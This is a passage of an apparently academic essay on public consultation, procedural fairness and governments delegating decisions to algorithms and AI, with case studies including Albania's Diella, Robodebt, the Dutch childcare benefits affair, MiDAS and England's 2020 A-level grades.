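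Scholars often cite Folger's 1977 experiment as evidence that people are less satisfied when they are consulted without influencing the decision, but one of its main results was the opposite. Grocke, Rossano and Tomasello (2018), in *Young children are more willing to accept group decisions*, describe how ten-year-old boys worked for a reward that a "manager" of the same age then divided. Some boys could tell the manager how they wanted it divided. When he gave them less than an equal share, the boys who had spoken were more satisfied than those who had not. Folger's later work suggested that voice can make people angrier when they learn that others also think the outcome is unfair, as residents might when they talk to each other after a planning meeting.

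Grocke and colleagues studied 160 children aged three and five, who played a game with a pig puppet and a cow puppet. The players could choose two stickers each or a division that gave one puppet three, the other puppet two and the child one. The puppets always chose the unequal division. Some children had no say, while others gave their opinion before the puppets overruled them. A third group also heard an excuse, such as that it was the pig's birthday, and a fourth heard the excuse and were then asked to agree.

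In a study by Grocke and colleagues, three-year-olds and five-year-olds both protested less when puppets asked them to agree. The researchers excluded three children who refused more than twice, which may have made the request look slightly more effective than it was. When the puppets ignored the children, three-year-olds protested less than five-year-olds, but three-year-olds protested more when the puppets asked for their opinion and then overruled it. The researchers suggest that the younger children did not expect a say until someone offered them one. Adults may respond differently, but a government that consults people about a road for the first time may create an expectation in the same way.

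Losing after a fair hearing can also change how people see themselves. *High procedural fairness*, a study of people's reactions at work, warns that people may evaluate themselves less favorably after a bad outcome if the procedure was fair. They may blame themselves because they cannot blame a biased process. A resident who loses a fair planning dispute might decide that she is no good at politics, which would lower her internal efficacy. If she thinks the council had already made up its mind, she is more likely to lose external efficacy instead.

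### Experiments on political decisions

*Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson et al., 2019) reports a large number of experiments on government decisions, some invented and some real. Fair procedures made people more willing to accept a decision, but whether they liked the outcome was by far the strongest influence. This is compatible with research suggesting that procedures matter most to people who think they have received an unfair outcome. A fair hearing may make someone less angry about losing her library, but still leave her much less content than a neighbour whose library stays open.

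Citizens' assemblies are a stricter test because they produce public advice that a government can visibly reject. Organisers draw members by lot, usually adjusting the draw so that the group resembles the population, and the members hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere tested reactions to such bodies in an online experiment with 3,102 people in Belgium, published in 2023. Compared with a decision by elected politicians alone, an assembly raised political support when the government adopted all its recommendations and lowered support when the government did not adopt them.

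Another recent experiment seems to contradict this. Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, recruited 181 online workers to consider proposals such as a $30-an-hour federal minimum wage. An automated interviewer asked people about their experiences of work, and some participants used a display to read and hear what others had said. All participants encountered decisions that went against their stated preferences, but those who used the display trusted the process more and thought the decisions more legitimate. The display did not consistently make them more willing to engage with people who disagreed.

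The difference may come from who overruled the participants. In the Belgian experiment, a government rejected citizens' advice. In Fulay and colleagues' study, participants were told that a majority vote had settled each proposal, so they had lost to people like themselves. People can accept being outvoted more easily than having officials ignore everyone. But nobody's wages depended on the study, and a worker facing a real pay cut might be less impressed by other people's stories.

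Experiments also cannot show what happens to people who spend months on a consultation. *Participatory Frustration*, a 2020 article by José Luis Fernández-Martínez and colleagues on local participation in Spain, describes participants who began with high hopes for the process and became disillusioned by its results. This qualitative evidence cannot establish how common such disillusionment is, but it suggests that the people most willing to take part may also be the ones who could lose the most faith.

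### France's Citizens' Convention for Climate

The best-known test of whether a government would follow an assembly's advice took place in France. After the yellow vest protests, which began in 2018 over a fuel tax, President Emmanuel Macron promised a convention of 150 people chosen by lot. It had to propose ways of cutting greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". Macron said its proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. On Arnstein's ladder, that promise moved the convention from placation towards partnership.

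France's Citizens' Convention for Climate met from October 2019 to June 2020 and made 149 proposals. Macron accepted all but three, rejecting a lower motorway speed limit, a tax on dividends and a change to the preamble of the constitution. Ministers and parliament then weakened many of the others. For example, the Convention wanted to end domestic flights where a train took less than four hours, but the law of August 2021 set the limit at two and a half. A separate plan to put environmental protection into the constitution's first article failed because the two houses could not agree on the wording.

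In February 2021 the members met again to grade the government's response. On average, they gave it 3.3 out of 10 for how far it had taken up their proposals and 2.5 for whether its decisions would bring France closer to the target. Some had already formed an association to defend their work. Their disappointment evidently didn't make them passive, though people who had given up weekends over nine months may be unusually persistent.

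The Convention's influence is harder to judge than these marks suggest. Parliament probably would not have debated so many climate measures together without it. But the flight rule resembled a condition the government attached to its rescue of Air France in spring 2020, before the Convention issued its final report. Members had been discussing such ideas for months, so they may have influenced that condition too. Counts of the proposals the government adopted vary widely, partly because ministers included measures that critics considered too diluted to count.

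Macron's promise made the shortfall easy to see. If he had asked only for advice, the same law might have looked fairly generous. Ireland's government promised its assembly less. In 2017 the assembly recommended relaxing the constitutional ban on abortion, and in a 2018 referendum two-thirds of voters supported removing it. Public opinion was already moving that way, so the assembly may have affected the timing and wording more than the result.

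### Three consultations on AI policy

Most consultations attract far less attention. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared how three governments sought public comment on AI policy in 2023 and 2024. Australia received 510 submissions, the United States 326 and Colombia 73. Even Australia's total was only about one submission per 50,000 people.

The governments heard from different groups. Individuals sent about three-quarters of the American comments but only 36 per cent of the 447 that Australia published. Companies, charities and universities were more prominent in Australia. In Colombia, 42 of the 73 respondents were academics. The American agency asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, which would put off most people without a professional interest.

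Colombia's ministry held its consultation from 29 January to 6 February 2024 and published the final policy on 12 February. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that its staff had analysed the comments and incorporated relevant ones. But the final document kept the draft's structure and content and identified no changes that came from the public. In the United States, a senior official said that his agency had "listened to concerns", but its report did not show how they had affected its conclusions.

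Australia published an account of what people had told it and what it planned to do. After some respondents called for specialist oversight, for example, it set up a temporary expert group to help design safeguards. Aaronson and Moreno nevertheless conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. That seems harsh on Australia, which at least let people connect their comments to a decision. Its account does not prove that the comments had any influence, however, since the government might have appointed experts anyway. The other two governments published no such account, but they may still have considered some comments. Software that summarises replies could reduce the work of producing these accounts, but ministers would still have to be willing to act on the replies.

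### Whether citizens want more say

Low response rates might mean that people are content to leave decisions to others. John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse made a broader version of this argument in *Stealth Democracy* (2002). They found that many Americans had little interest in most policy questions and disliked the arguments and compromises of politics. They argued that people mainly want decision makers who are not self-interested, and want a say largely to stop politicians from taking advantage of them. If this is right, more consultation would annoy many citizens, and better safeguards against self-interest would do more for trust.

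Michael Neblo and colleagues challenged Hibbing and Theiss-Morse's account in *Who Wants to Deliberate, and Why?* (2010). They asked Americans how willing they were to join political discussions and invited some to real online sessions with their member of Congress. Interest was wider than the account implies, and it was often strongest among people who took little part in ordinary party politics. Some people who seem to dislike politics may therefore dislike only the kinds available to them. However, agreeing to one session is a smaller commitment than attending meetings for a year.

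Some people may also stay silent because they expect a reply to have little effect. Aaronson and Moreno cite an OECD survey in which, on average, only 32 per cent of people thought it likely that their government would adopt views expressed in a public consultation. Someone who expects no effect has good reason not to reply, even if she would like more influence. None of the three governments publicised its AI consultation widely, so many people who did not reply had probably never heard of it.

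### When people notice

Researchers have rarely measured external efficacy before and after a consultation that did not affect the decision, so its effects must be inferred from studies of fairness, support and satisfaction. The risk of harm seems greatest when a government makes an explicit promise, participants put in substantial effort, and they can compare their advice with the decision. All three conditions applied in France. Macron could have lowered the risk by stating in advance which choices were open, although fewer people might then have thought the Convention worth their time.

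People are less likely to notice that a consultation had no effect when they like the decision, because they have little reason to ask whether their replies affected it. They may also miss this when the subject is technical or officials never publish the replies. In Colombia, for example, respondents would have had to compare two versions of a policy document to look for their own suggestions. Such consultations probably do most of their harm to the few who take part, because people who never hear about them cannot be disappointed.

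When people are consulted repeatedly, they can more easily see that their answers change nothing. Arnstein describes poor neighbourhoods where researchers surveyed residents so often that some began to demand a fee. One woman complained that nothing ever came of the questions, while the interviewer earned $3 an hour and her washing did not get done.

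## Delegation of public decisions to algorithms and AI systems

Algorithmic delegation means having an automated system make or shape public decisions. The system may be anything from a fixed formula to an AI agent that acts by itself. Residents who think their council ignored a consultation know which councillors made the decision, but they may not if the council relied on software. As the software does more, it usually becomes harder to find an official who can explain a decision, and harder for the authority to go back to doing the work without it.

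### Formulas and risk scores

A fixed formula delegates the least. Britain's state pension, for example, rises each April by inflation, average wage growth or 2.5 per cent, whichever is highest. Politicians chose this "triple lock", anyone can check the calculation, and ministers have to defend it in parliament. They can also suspend it, as they did in 2021, when wage growth exceeded 8 per cent, partly because people were returning to full pay after the pandemic. The government passed a law that left wages out of the formula for a year. Pensions rose by 3.1 per cent, and opponents accused the government of breaking an election promise.

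Formulas are harder to check when a programmer has to turn a vague law into code. A benefit rule might refer to "monthly income" without specifying what happens when an employer pays a claimant on 1 March and again on 31 March. The person who decides whether she should count as having earned twice as much that month may be a contractor whom no minister has met. The minister still answers for the rule, but she may learn about the contractor's decision only when claimants complain.

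Developers build statistical risk scores from patterns in past cases. Since 2017, judges in New Jersey have received such scores when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. The scores use nine factors, including the defendant's age and any missed court dates. The judge still decides, the defendant can appeal, and the developers have published how the scores work. By contrast, the manufacturer of COMPAS, a score used by Wisconsin judges, kept its method secret. In 2016 the state's supreme court let judges continue using COMPAS, on condition that they received written warnings about its limits.

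Risk scores also involve political choices. Suppose a score sorts 1,000 defendants into three groups. In the riskiest group of 100, half would miss a court date if released. In the next group of 300, a fifth would, and among the other 600 hardly anyone would. Detaining the riskiest group prevents 50 missed hearings but jails 50 people who would have turned up. Detaining the next group as well prevents 60 more missed hearings but jails another 240 people who would have turned up. No one can tell from the data alone whether that is worth doing, just as no one can tell from an economic forecast how much unemployment to accept to bring inflation down. Whoever decides which scores to label "high risk" makes part of that decision for the judge.

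A judge can ignore a defendant's risk score, but if she releases someone labeled high-risk who then commits a robbery, newspapers may blame her. If she follows the score, she can cite it to justify her decision. A risk score can therefore have more influence than its formal status as advice suggests. A state could still abolish the scores fairly easily, because its judges have continued to hear the cases.

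### Language models and agents

Officials can use a language model to draft letters, summarise evidence or suggest options without letting it decide anything. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he often consulted AI chatbots for a second opinion. Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, has announced a trial of AI modules in the administration's legal departments and plans to extend it to all levels, according to Actualno's *Албания подготвя национална програма за изкуствен интелект*.

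A minister who accepts advice drafted by an AI model still makes the decision, and parliament can question her about it. But the draft influences which options she considers. If it lists merging, shrinking or closing a failing hospital as the choices, a busy minister may never think of giving the hospital more money. Human advisers leave things out too, but she can ask them why, and other departments have different advisers. If every department uses the same model, they may all overlook the same option. Officials can stop using the model as long as they can still write the advice themselves.

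An AI agent carries out a task in several steps without a person approving each one. Wuttke and colleagues describe an assistant that could interpret a citizen's request for a housing subsidy, retrieve her records, fill in the forms and submit them. More advanced systems could make preliminary decisions in routine cases and pass unclear ones to officials. Suppose an agency gets 10 million claims a year, and its software passes 2 per cent of them to officials and decides the rest, making a mistake in one case in a thousand. About 9,800 people a year would then receive a wrong decision that no official had seen.

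The most important decision people make in such an agency is which rule to use for passing cases to officials. A claimant could question the manager who set the rule, but the manager could not easily tell her why she got no money, because nobody had considered her claim. If the government wanted to go back to having officials decide every case, it would have to hire and train enough of them to handle the other 9.8 million.

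### The AI mayor and the AI minister

In 2018 Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, a city in western Tokyo, promising to let AI guide its policies. His posters showed a robot, but the candidate was Matsuda himself, and if he had won, voters could have removed him at the next election. He came third, with about 4,000 votes.

In January 2025, Albania's government launched Diella, a virtual assistant that helps people use its website for public services. In September, Prime Minister Edi Rama gave Diella the title of "minister" in his new cabinet. Dawn reported that he promised the AI would take all decisions on public tenders and make them "100 per cent corruption-free".

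A year later it was still unclear what part Diella played in tenders. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) reports that, according to the head of the Public Procurement Agency, the project was still in development and officials had only just drafted its technical specifications. Diella has no staff, building or budget of its own. The state's information technology agency, AKSHI, built and runs it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. Prosecutors have accused managers at AKSHI of rigging tenders in return for bribes. Nothing so far suggests that anyone used Diella for this, but the case shows a weakness in Rama's promise, because companies may still be able to bribe the people who run the software.

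The presidential decrees that formed the government made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, so he presented it to parliament within his own speaking time, as Koha's *“Diella” speaks in the Assembly* reports. An animated woman in traditional Albanian dress delivered a recorded speech on the screen. Members of parliament could not question the recording, although they could challenge Rama.

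Thirty-nine opposition members asked Albania's Constitutional Court to annul the parts of the decrees concerning Diella, arguing that the president had created a new ministry without a constitutional basis. The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons a month later. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the court held that Diella is an AI platform that cannot act independently, and that the decrees had not appointed it to the cabinet. Software cannot create, extend or transfer a public power, so an official who uses it remains responsible for what it does. The court also said that authorities must be able to suspend such a system if someone might manipulate its data.

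The ruling clarified who is responsible for Diella, but the judges did not examine how the government used the system. They rejected the case because the decrees concerned one person, the prime minister, and laid down no general rules. They also found that the opposition members had identified no power of their own that the decrees infringed. Two judges dissented and would have annulled the provisions, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

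Rama could withdraw Diella from tenders fairly easily, since it has apparently not taken over any decisions there. Tirana Times reports that the actor Anila Bisha has sued to suspend the avatar, claiming that her contract allowed the use of her image only for the assistant on the website. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that Rama has also announced a second system, Gjoni, for some procurement tasks, and has said that people will be able to check each tender by hand. If he keeps to that, Diella may have less influence over decisions than the risk score used in New Jersey.

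### How software differs from an independent agency

Parliament usually creates an independent agency by passing a law, and members can debate the agency's aims, its powers and who appoints its head. But public authorities often buy software through a purchasing department, and elected representatives may never vote on the system or learn that it contains a policy choice, such as the score above which inspectors visit a family.

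Buying AI also weakens the authority's control. Wuttke and colleagues note that standard principal-agent theory assumes the principal sets the terms and the agent accepts or rejects them. A government that buys AI often has to accept a supplier's standard product and terms, and may depend on the supplier's computers. It is still a principal, but it has less power to set the terms than a parliament writing a law.

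An independent agency also has a person at its head. The governor of a central bank gives press conferences, explains rate rises to members of parliament and may resign after a serious mistake. When software makes a serious mistake, a parliamentary committee can summon the head of the department that bought it, who may not understand how it works, or the supplier, who did not choose its purpose. Governments can name a responsible official in advance, as Albania did by decree, but that official may know little about individual decisions.

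Human agents and software also go wrong for different reasons. The head of a regulator may favour an industry because she hopes to work in it later. Wuttke and colleagues note that software has no such motives, but biased data or a badly specified goal can also produce results the government did not want. Governments have long experience of choosing honest officials and dismissing bad ones, but that does not help much with software, so they have to test its results instead.

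Software is in some ways easier to control than officials are. An auditor can run 10,000 invented claims through a program, changing one detail at a time, to see whether a claimant's address, for example, affects the result. Nobody could test an official this way. A minister can also change a formula for every claimant at once, whereas new guidance to thousands of caseworkers takes time to have any effect. These advantages depend on the government having access to the system and staff who can understand the test results.

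Governments may lose expert staff as they automate decisions. Wuttke and colleagues build on research by the political scientist Kenneth Abbott and others, who argue that governments and others who delegate want competent agents but have difficulty overruling agents who know far more than they do. Independent agencies pose this problem too, but their expertise usually stays within the state. If a British government wanted to set interest rates itself again, it could ask the Bank of England's economists for advice, as chancellors did before 1997.

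When software takes over public decisions, the expertise to make them may disappear from public service altogether. Suppose a benefits office dismisses 80 of its 100 caseworkers after installing an AI system. Five years later, the other 20 have mostly been approving its decisions, and new recruits have never assessed a claim from the beginning. The minister can legally cancel the contract at any time, but in practice she would have to buy another system. By contrast, parliament may find it legally or politically difficult to take back powers from an independent agency, but it would usually find people who could do the work.

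### Depoliticization by software

All three tactics that Flinders and Buller identified can work through software. A minister uses the institutional tactic when she leaves a system to a technology agency or a contractor and refers complaints there. She uses the rule-based tactic when she argues that a formula left her no choice. She uses preference-shaping when she persuades people that software is neutral, so there is nothing to argue about. Diella's recorded speech included a promise of decisions free of prejudice and favouritism, and the line "I have no personal ambitions or interests" (in translation). That may be true of the software, but the people who choose its criteria and run it have personal ambitions and interests.

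Software can also depoliticize a decision without anyone intending it. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, apply the concept to four private technologies: ad blockers, recommender systems, automated financial advisers and spam filters. In 2019, for example, Google announced a redesign of Chrome's extension system that substantially reduced what ad blockers could do, without banning them. Google justified the change by citing security and speed, so a dispute about what people should be able to block became a technical matter.

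Gamba and colleagues found that with spam filters, people's inboxes improved greatly but the organised ability to challenge the rules collapsed. The same could happen in government. Claimants might get faster and more accurate decisions, while charities and unions lose the chance to argue with anybody about the criteria. The comparison has limits, because people can switch browsers but not tax offices. Citizens also have votes and courts, which browser users mostly lack.

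Some decisions that matter to governments may be made even further away. Gamba and colleagues examine the Model Context Protocol, a technical standard through which AI agents connect to data and other software. Anthropic released it in 2024 and later donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, whose board consists of technology companies. Organisations representing users have no formal standing there. A ministry that buys agents built on this standard would inherit choices that its parliament never discussed, though Gamba and colleagues think the standard is new enough for outsiders to change.

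The philosopher John Danaher argues in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that algorithms could threaten the legitimacy of government even if they produce better results. Citizens may lose the chance to take part in public decisions and to understand the reasons for them, and a legitimate government has to offer both. In Scharpf's terms, output legitimacy would rise while input legitimacy fell. Danaher adapted the argument from David Estlund's discussion of rule by the wise, replacing the wise with algorithms. Estlund argues that even if political questions have better and worse answers, and some people are better at finding them, it does not follow that those people should rule, because citizens could reasonably disagree about who is wise enough to have authority over them.

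Danaher doubts that either resisting algorithms or finding ways to live with them would succeed without sacrificing other things people value. Resisting would mean giving up faster or more accurate decisions. Living with them might mean having officials review the results, but reviewers can do little if they don't understand how a system reached its answer.

One objection to Danaher's argument is that ordinary people already take no part in most public decisions. A woman who applies for a disability payment doesn't help decide her claim, and she may never learn how the official weighed her evidence. She has a say mainly through parliament, which writes the rules. If parliament openly chose the criteria that a system applies, she would lose much less than Danaher fears. His argument is therefore weak against the triple lock, which is easier to understand than most officials' judgements, but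 much stronger against a complex model whose criteria no elected body has chosen.

### Experiments on attitudes to AI in government

People seem more willing to accept AI when it assists human judgement than when it replaces it. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, found this pattern in a review of 251 studies, 21 of which concerned public administration. Nearly 60 per cent of the studies relied on surveys and only about 12 per cent used survey experiments, so most measured opinions without testing what causes them.

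Wuttke and colleagues did test causes. They expected people to like faster services at first, then object as they noticed the drawbacks of delegating to AI. They concentrated on three drawbacks: people may be unable to find out how an AI system reaches its decisions, the government may be unable to manage without it, and citizens may be unable to challenge the results. They analysed answers from 1,198 of the British participants who had read about tax, welfare and bail decisions, after excluding three who failed both attention checks.

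Reading about the benefits of AI raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a scale from 1 to 7, as Wuttke and colleagues had predicted. But it also increased people's sense of losing control by 0.36 points, from an average of 4.14. The researchers asked participants whether "we are losing control over the important decisions of government" and whether anonymous forces made the decisions that affected people's lives. Trust and the sense of losing control both rose on all three topics. Automating services could therefore increase trust in a government while making citizens feel they have less influence over it.

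Opinions changed much more when the description included one of the costs. The sense of losing control rose to 5.43 when the text described a government that depended on AI or a system whose way of deciding nobody could tell, and to 5.36 when it described decisions that people could not properly challenge. In the dependency group, 82 per cent scored above the middle of the scale. Trust fell below that of people who had read about officials. Between 66 and 71 per cent of those who read about any of these costs wanted the state to use less AI.

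In a trial run with 301 other people, Wuttke and colleagues also asked whether participants could effectively challenge a state decision if they felt unfairly treated. People who read that AI decisions were hard to challenge scored 0.9 points lower than those who read about officials. This question is closer to external efficacy than anything in the studies of central banks, though it concerns people's own cases rather than their influence over policy.

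Strong wording probably contributed to the large effects. In the tax example, the dependency text described the authority as "at the mercy of the AI system", and the text about challenging decisions ended with the phrase "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". That text also said that an "anonymous machine" made the most important decisions. Participants then rated a statement about anonymous forces, so some may have been repeating what they had just read.

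The comparison was also uneven, because none of the participants read about officials who ignored appeals or favoured the wealthy. Such a description might have lowered trust just as much, in which case people were reacting to bad administration rather than to AI. A fairer test would describe officials and software as having the same faults.

Wuttke and colleagues used the descriptions of drawbacks to imitate what the public might learn later, but they did not track anyone's opinions over time. They acknowledge that the cases were hypothetical and that their participants, though similar to the British population in age, sex and politics, were not a random sample. Real claimants may react more strongly, and several governments had already seen how angry people can become when automated systems fail.

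People's views on AI decision-making also depend on who would otherwise decide. In a summer 2024 survey reported in *Ad Machina*, DiGiuseppe asked about 2,500 Americans whether AI should set the Federal Reserve's interest rate. Donald Trump had first appointed Jerome Powell, then the bank's chair, and Joe Biden had reappointed him, so the researchers could truthfully describe him as either president's appointee. Participants were more willing to let AI set the rate when they read that the other party's president had appointed Powell than when they read that their own had.

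Among people whose view of Powell's politics changed because of this information, the effect was 60 per cent of a standard deviation (margin of error 27 to 94 per cent). This is a difference between two groups, so it doesn't show that most Americans wanted AI to set interest rates. But the result resembles the finding that Americans supported the Federal Reserve's independence more when they read that the other party would otherwise gain power over it. In both experiments, people seem to have favoured delegation partly to keep decisions away from their opponents. Software may serve that purpose only while both sides consider it neutral, and they may no longer do so once one party's government has chosen the supplier.

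## Automated welfare and grading scandals and the return of political conflict

Repoliticization is the return of a depoliticized decision to open political dispute. A minister who has handed decisions to software can leave complaints to the department that runs it, until enough people show that the results are wrong and ask who chose the rule. Repoliticization happened this way in Australia, the Netherlands, Michigan and England. It took four days in England and years in the other three places, although the English errors were much less harmful.

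### Robodebt

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, so that people get help in the fortnights when they are out of work. Officials used to compare the income claimants reported with annual figures from the tax office and investigate about 20,000 of the largest discrepancies a year, asking employers for details where necessary. In its 2015 budget, the Liberal-National government replaced most of this work with an automated process, which became known as Robodebt. According to the royal commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the government planned to pursue 866,857 discrepancies from three tax years.

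The software divided a person's annual income evenly among the fortnights in the period under review. In a simplified, invented example, a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar the claimant earns above A$100. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December and claims nothing. She then loses her job, truthfully reports no income for the next 13 fortnights and receives the full A$500 each time. Australia's tax year runs from July to June, so the tax office records a single income of A$26,000 for her, which averages A$1,000 over 26 fortnights. On that income she would have been entitled to only A$50, so the software calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total. The department adds a 10 per cent penalty and demands A$6,435, although she owes nothing.

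The calculation would have been right if her employer had told the tax office exactly when she worked, but employers only had to report the tax year. The expert who analysed the scheme for the commission wrote in The Conversation that students were especially likely to have uneven earnings because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

People could dispute a debt by producing old payslips, sometimes from five years earlier, though the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some former claimants never got the letters because they had moved. Others confirmed the annual figure online because it was correct, but the department had not warned them that it would average the figure. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

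Government lawyers advised in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The cabinet approved the scheme on the basis of a paper that did not mention averaging and included a false statement that the way income was assessed would not change. When newspapers reported many mistaken debts in the summer of 2016–17, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2017) investigated and criticised the system's usability and transparency, but did not question its legality. Members of the tribunal that heard appeals ruled several times that an average could not prove a debt. The department corrected those claimants' cases but kept averaging other people's income. The tribunal did not publish the decisions, so other claimants could not use them.

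Two claimants ended the scheme by going to the Federal Court in 2019. The department recalculated the first woman's debt as zero, which let it avoid a ruling. The government settled the second case after its Solicitor-General advised that averages alone could not establish a debt. The court declared that the debt in that case had no proper basis. In November 2019 the government stopped relying on averages alone. It later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts totalling A$1.751 billion. According to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*, the commission found that the scheme had caused at least three known suicides.

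### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance and pay part of the cost themselves. For more than a decade, the tax authority reclaimed a whole year's benefit from parents who could not prove that they had paid their full share. For example, a mother who received €10,000 towards childcare costing €12,000 would have had to repay all €10,000 if she could prove only €1,900 of her €2,000 contribution. If officials decided that she had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, they could also refuse to let her repay in instalments.

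The affair was only partly the failure of an algorithm. From 2013 the authority chose whom to check with the help of a model that scored applications for risk, partly by whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection regulator found this unlawful and discriminatory in 2020. But the rule that ruined people came from the authority's strict reading of the law, which judges upheld until October 2019. Choosing parents at random would have spread the harm more evenly, but it would have been just as severe for those chosen.

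Eva González Pérez, a lawyer, began representing parents in 2014 after the authority stopped payments to families who used a particular childminding agency. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt from a governing party and Renske Leijten from the opposition, kept asking questions, and journalists published internal documents. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"), which criticised ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The government resigned the next month. By March 2026 the state had recognised more than 43,000 of the 69,000 applicants as victims, according to the government notice *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (Rijksoverheid, 2026).

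### MiDAS

Michigan had to borrow heavily from the federal government to pay unemployment benefits during the recession after the 2008 financial crisis. Its unemployment agency owed $3.8 billion in 2010, according to an explainer from the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). In October 2013 the state began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to find fraud. The software compared what claimants had reported with employers' records, sometimes after spreading a quarter's earnings evenly over its weeks, much as Robodebt did with a year's earnings. If the figures did not match, the agency sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the claimant no longer used. If the claimant did not reply within about ten days, the software recorded a finding of fraud. The state then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times as much, so someone who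 had received $2,000 could owe $10,000.

By early 2017 the state had confirmed that more than 20,000 of about 50,000 fraud findings were false, and expected to find more. The state also acknowledged that 93 per cent of the findings that no human had reviewed were wrong, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) gives a similar figure of 92 per cent, but that figure comes from appeals, and people with a good case are more likely to appeal. The state's auditor found that the agency had not properly notified people of the accusations, so many could not appeal in time.

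Legal aid lawyers and a trade union sued in 2015, and the agency stopped making automatic findings in August of that year. Michigan Building Trades reports that the state later announced $20.8 million in refunds, and that some families had by then lost their homes or gone bankrupt. Victims sued for damages, but the state's supreme court did not rule that they were entitled to any until 2022 (Michigan Public, 2022).

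### The A-level grades

When the pandemic closed England's schools in 2020, the government cancelled A-levels, the exams on which most university places depend. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers to estimate each student's grade and to rank the students in each subject. Ofqual calculated that the teachers' estimates would have raised the share of A* grades, the highest, from 7.7 to 13.9 per cent in a single year. It wrote in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) that it also wanted to keep students whose teachers had been strict from losing out to those whose teachers had been lenient.

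Its model predicted how many of each grade a school should get in each subject from the school's past results, adjusted for its current students' earlier exam results. Suppose 25 students take chemistry at a college where 4 per cent have usually got an A* and 16 per cent an A. If these students did as well as their predecessors in earlier exams, the college gets one A* and four As, and the teachers' ranking determines who receives them. The second-ranked student gets an A even if she is better at chemistry than every previous student ranked second there. For groups of fewer than 15, the model gave more weight to the teachers' generous estimates. Small groups are common in private schools, where the share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 0.3 points in sixth-form and further education colleges.

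Students received their results on 13 August. The Guardian reported that 39.1 per cent of about 700,000 teacher estimates had been lowered, 3.5 per cent by two grades or more, and only 2.2 per cent raised. Nobody had sat the exams, so it is hard to say how many of these grades were wrong. Ofqual tested the model on 2019 data and found that in 51 of 55 subjects it put more than 90 per cent of students within one grade of their real result. But a student can lose a university place over one grade, and the tests used rankings from real exam marks, which were probably more accurate than the teachers' rankings. George Constantinides, an engineer quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert comments on the Ofqual interim report* (2020), warned that the method was likely to disadvantage schools that were good at narrowing gaps.

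The evidence that the model was unfair to poorer students is less clear than the headlines suggested. Carr (2020) reported that their grades had fallen by more than those of better-off students. Ofqual replied in *Annex Q* (2020) that the adjustments were similar overall, with better-off students losing more at A and A* and poorer students losing more at lower grades. By then the argument mattered little. On 17 August, after a weekend of protests, the government and Ofqual announced that students would get the higher of the teacher's estimate and the model's grade. *Grading gaps in summer 2020*, a later official analysis, says the change was made because the calculated grades "did not command public confidence".

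### Why four days in one case and years in the others

The students received the bad news on the same morning and could compare results with their friends. Many knew or could ask what their teachers had estimated, so they could see that a calculation, not their own work, had lost them their university places. Universities were about to give those places away, so the government could gain nothing by delaying. Scotland had abandoned a similar method two days before the English results came out. Ministers also had a complete set of replacement grades ready, and using them cost the Treasury little.

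People on welfare got their letters at different times and often did not know that anyone else had received one, so some assumed the mistake was their own. A letter that treats someone as a fraudster and demands money is also much harder to show to friends or a reporter than a disappointing grade. Replacing the calculation would have cost the government money, because it had already counted the expected savings in its budget.

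Publicity alone did not stop Robodebt. By December 2016 the department was sending 20,000 notices a week, and stories about the scheme were widespread in the press and on social media. Ministers responded by attacking people who complained, and the scheme continued for almost three more years. The commission found that welfare fraud was minuscule, but politicians had spent years suggesting otherwise. In January 2015 Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". People whom the public already suspects have to prove their innocence before others will discuss the rule. The 18-year-olds waiting for their grades did not face this obstacle, because no minister could plausibly call them cheats.

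In the three slower cases, victims needed somebody who could obtain documents or force an answer. González Pérez went to court, Omtzigt and Leijten questioned ministers, and lawyers in Michigan made the state review its own findings. Politicians who stood to gain also helped to turn errors into a political conflict. Australia's Labor Party promised a royal commission before the 2022 election and set one up after winning. In its statement on the findings, published by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet as *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the Labor government blamed "Liberal Ministers" for ignoring warnings over almost five years. Four cases are too few to show how much each of these conditions matters, but a scattered, distrusted group without allies probably has little chance of starting such a conflict.

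### Who took the blame

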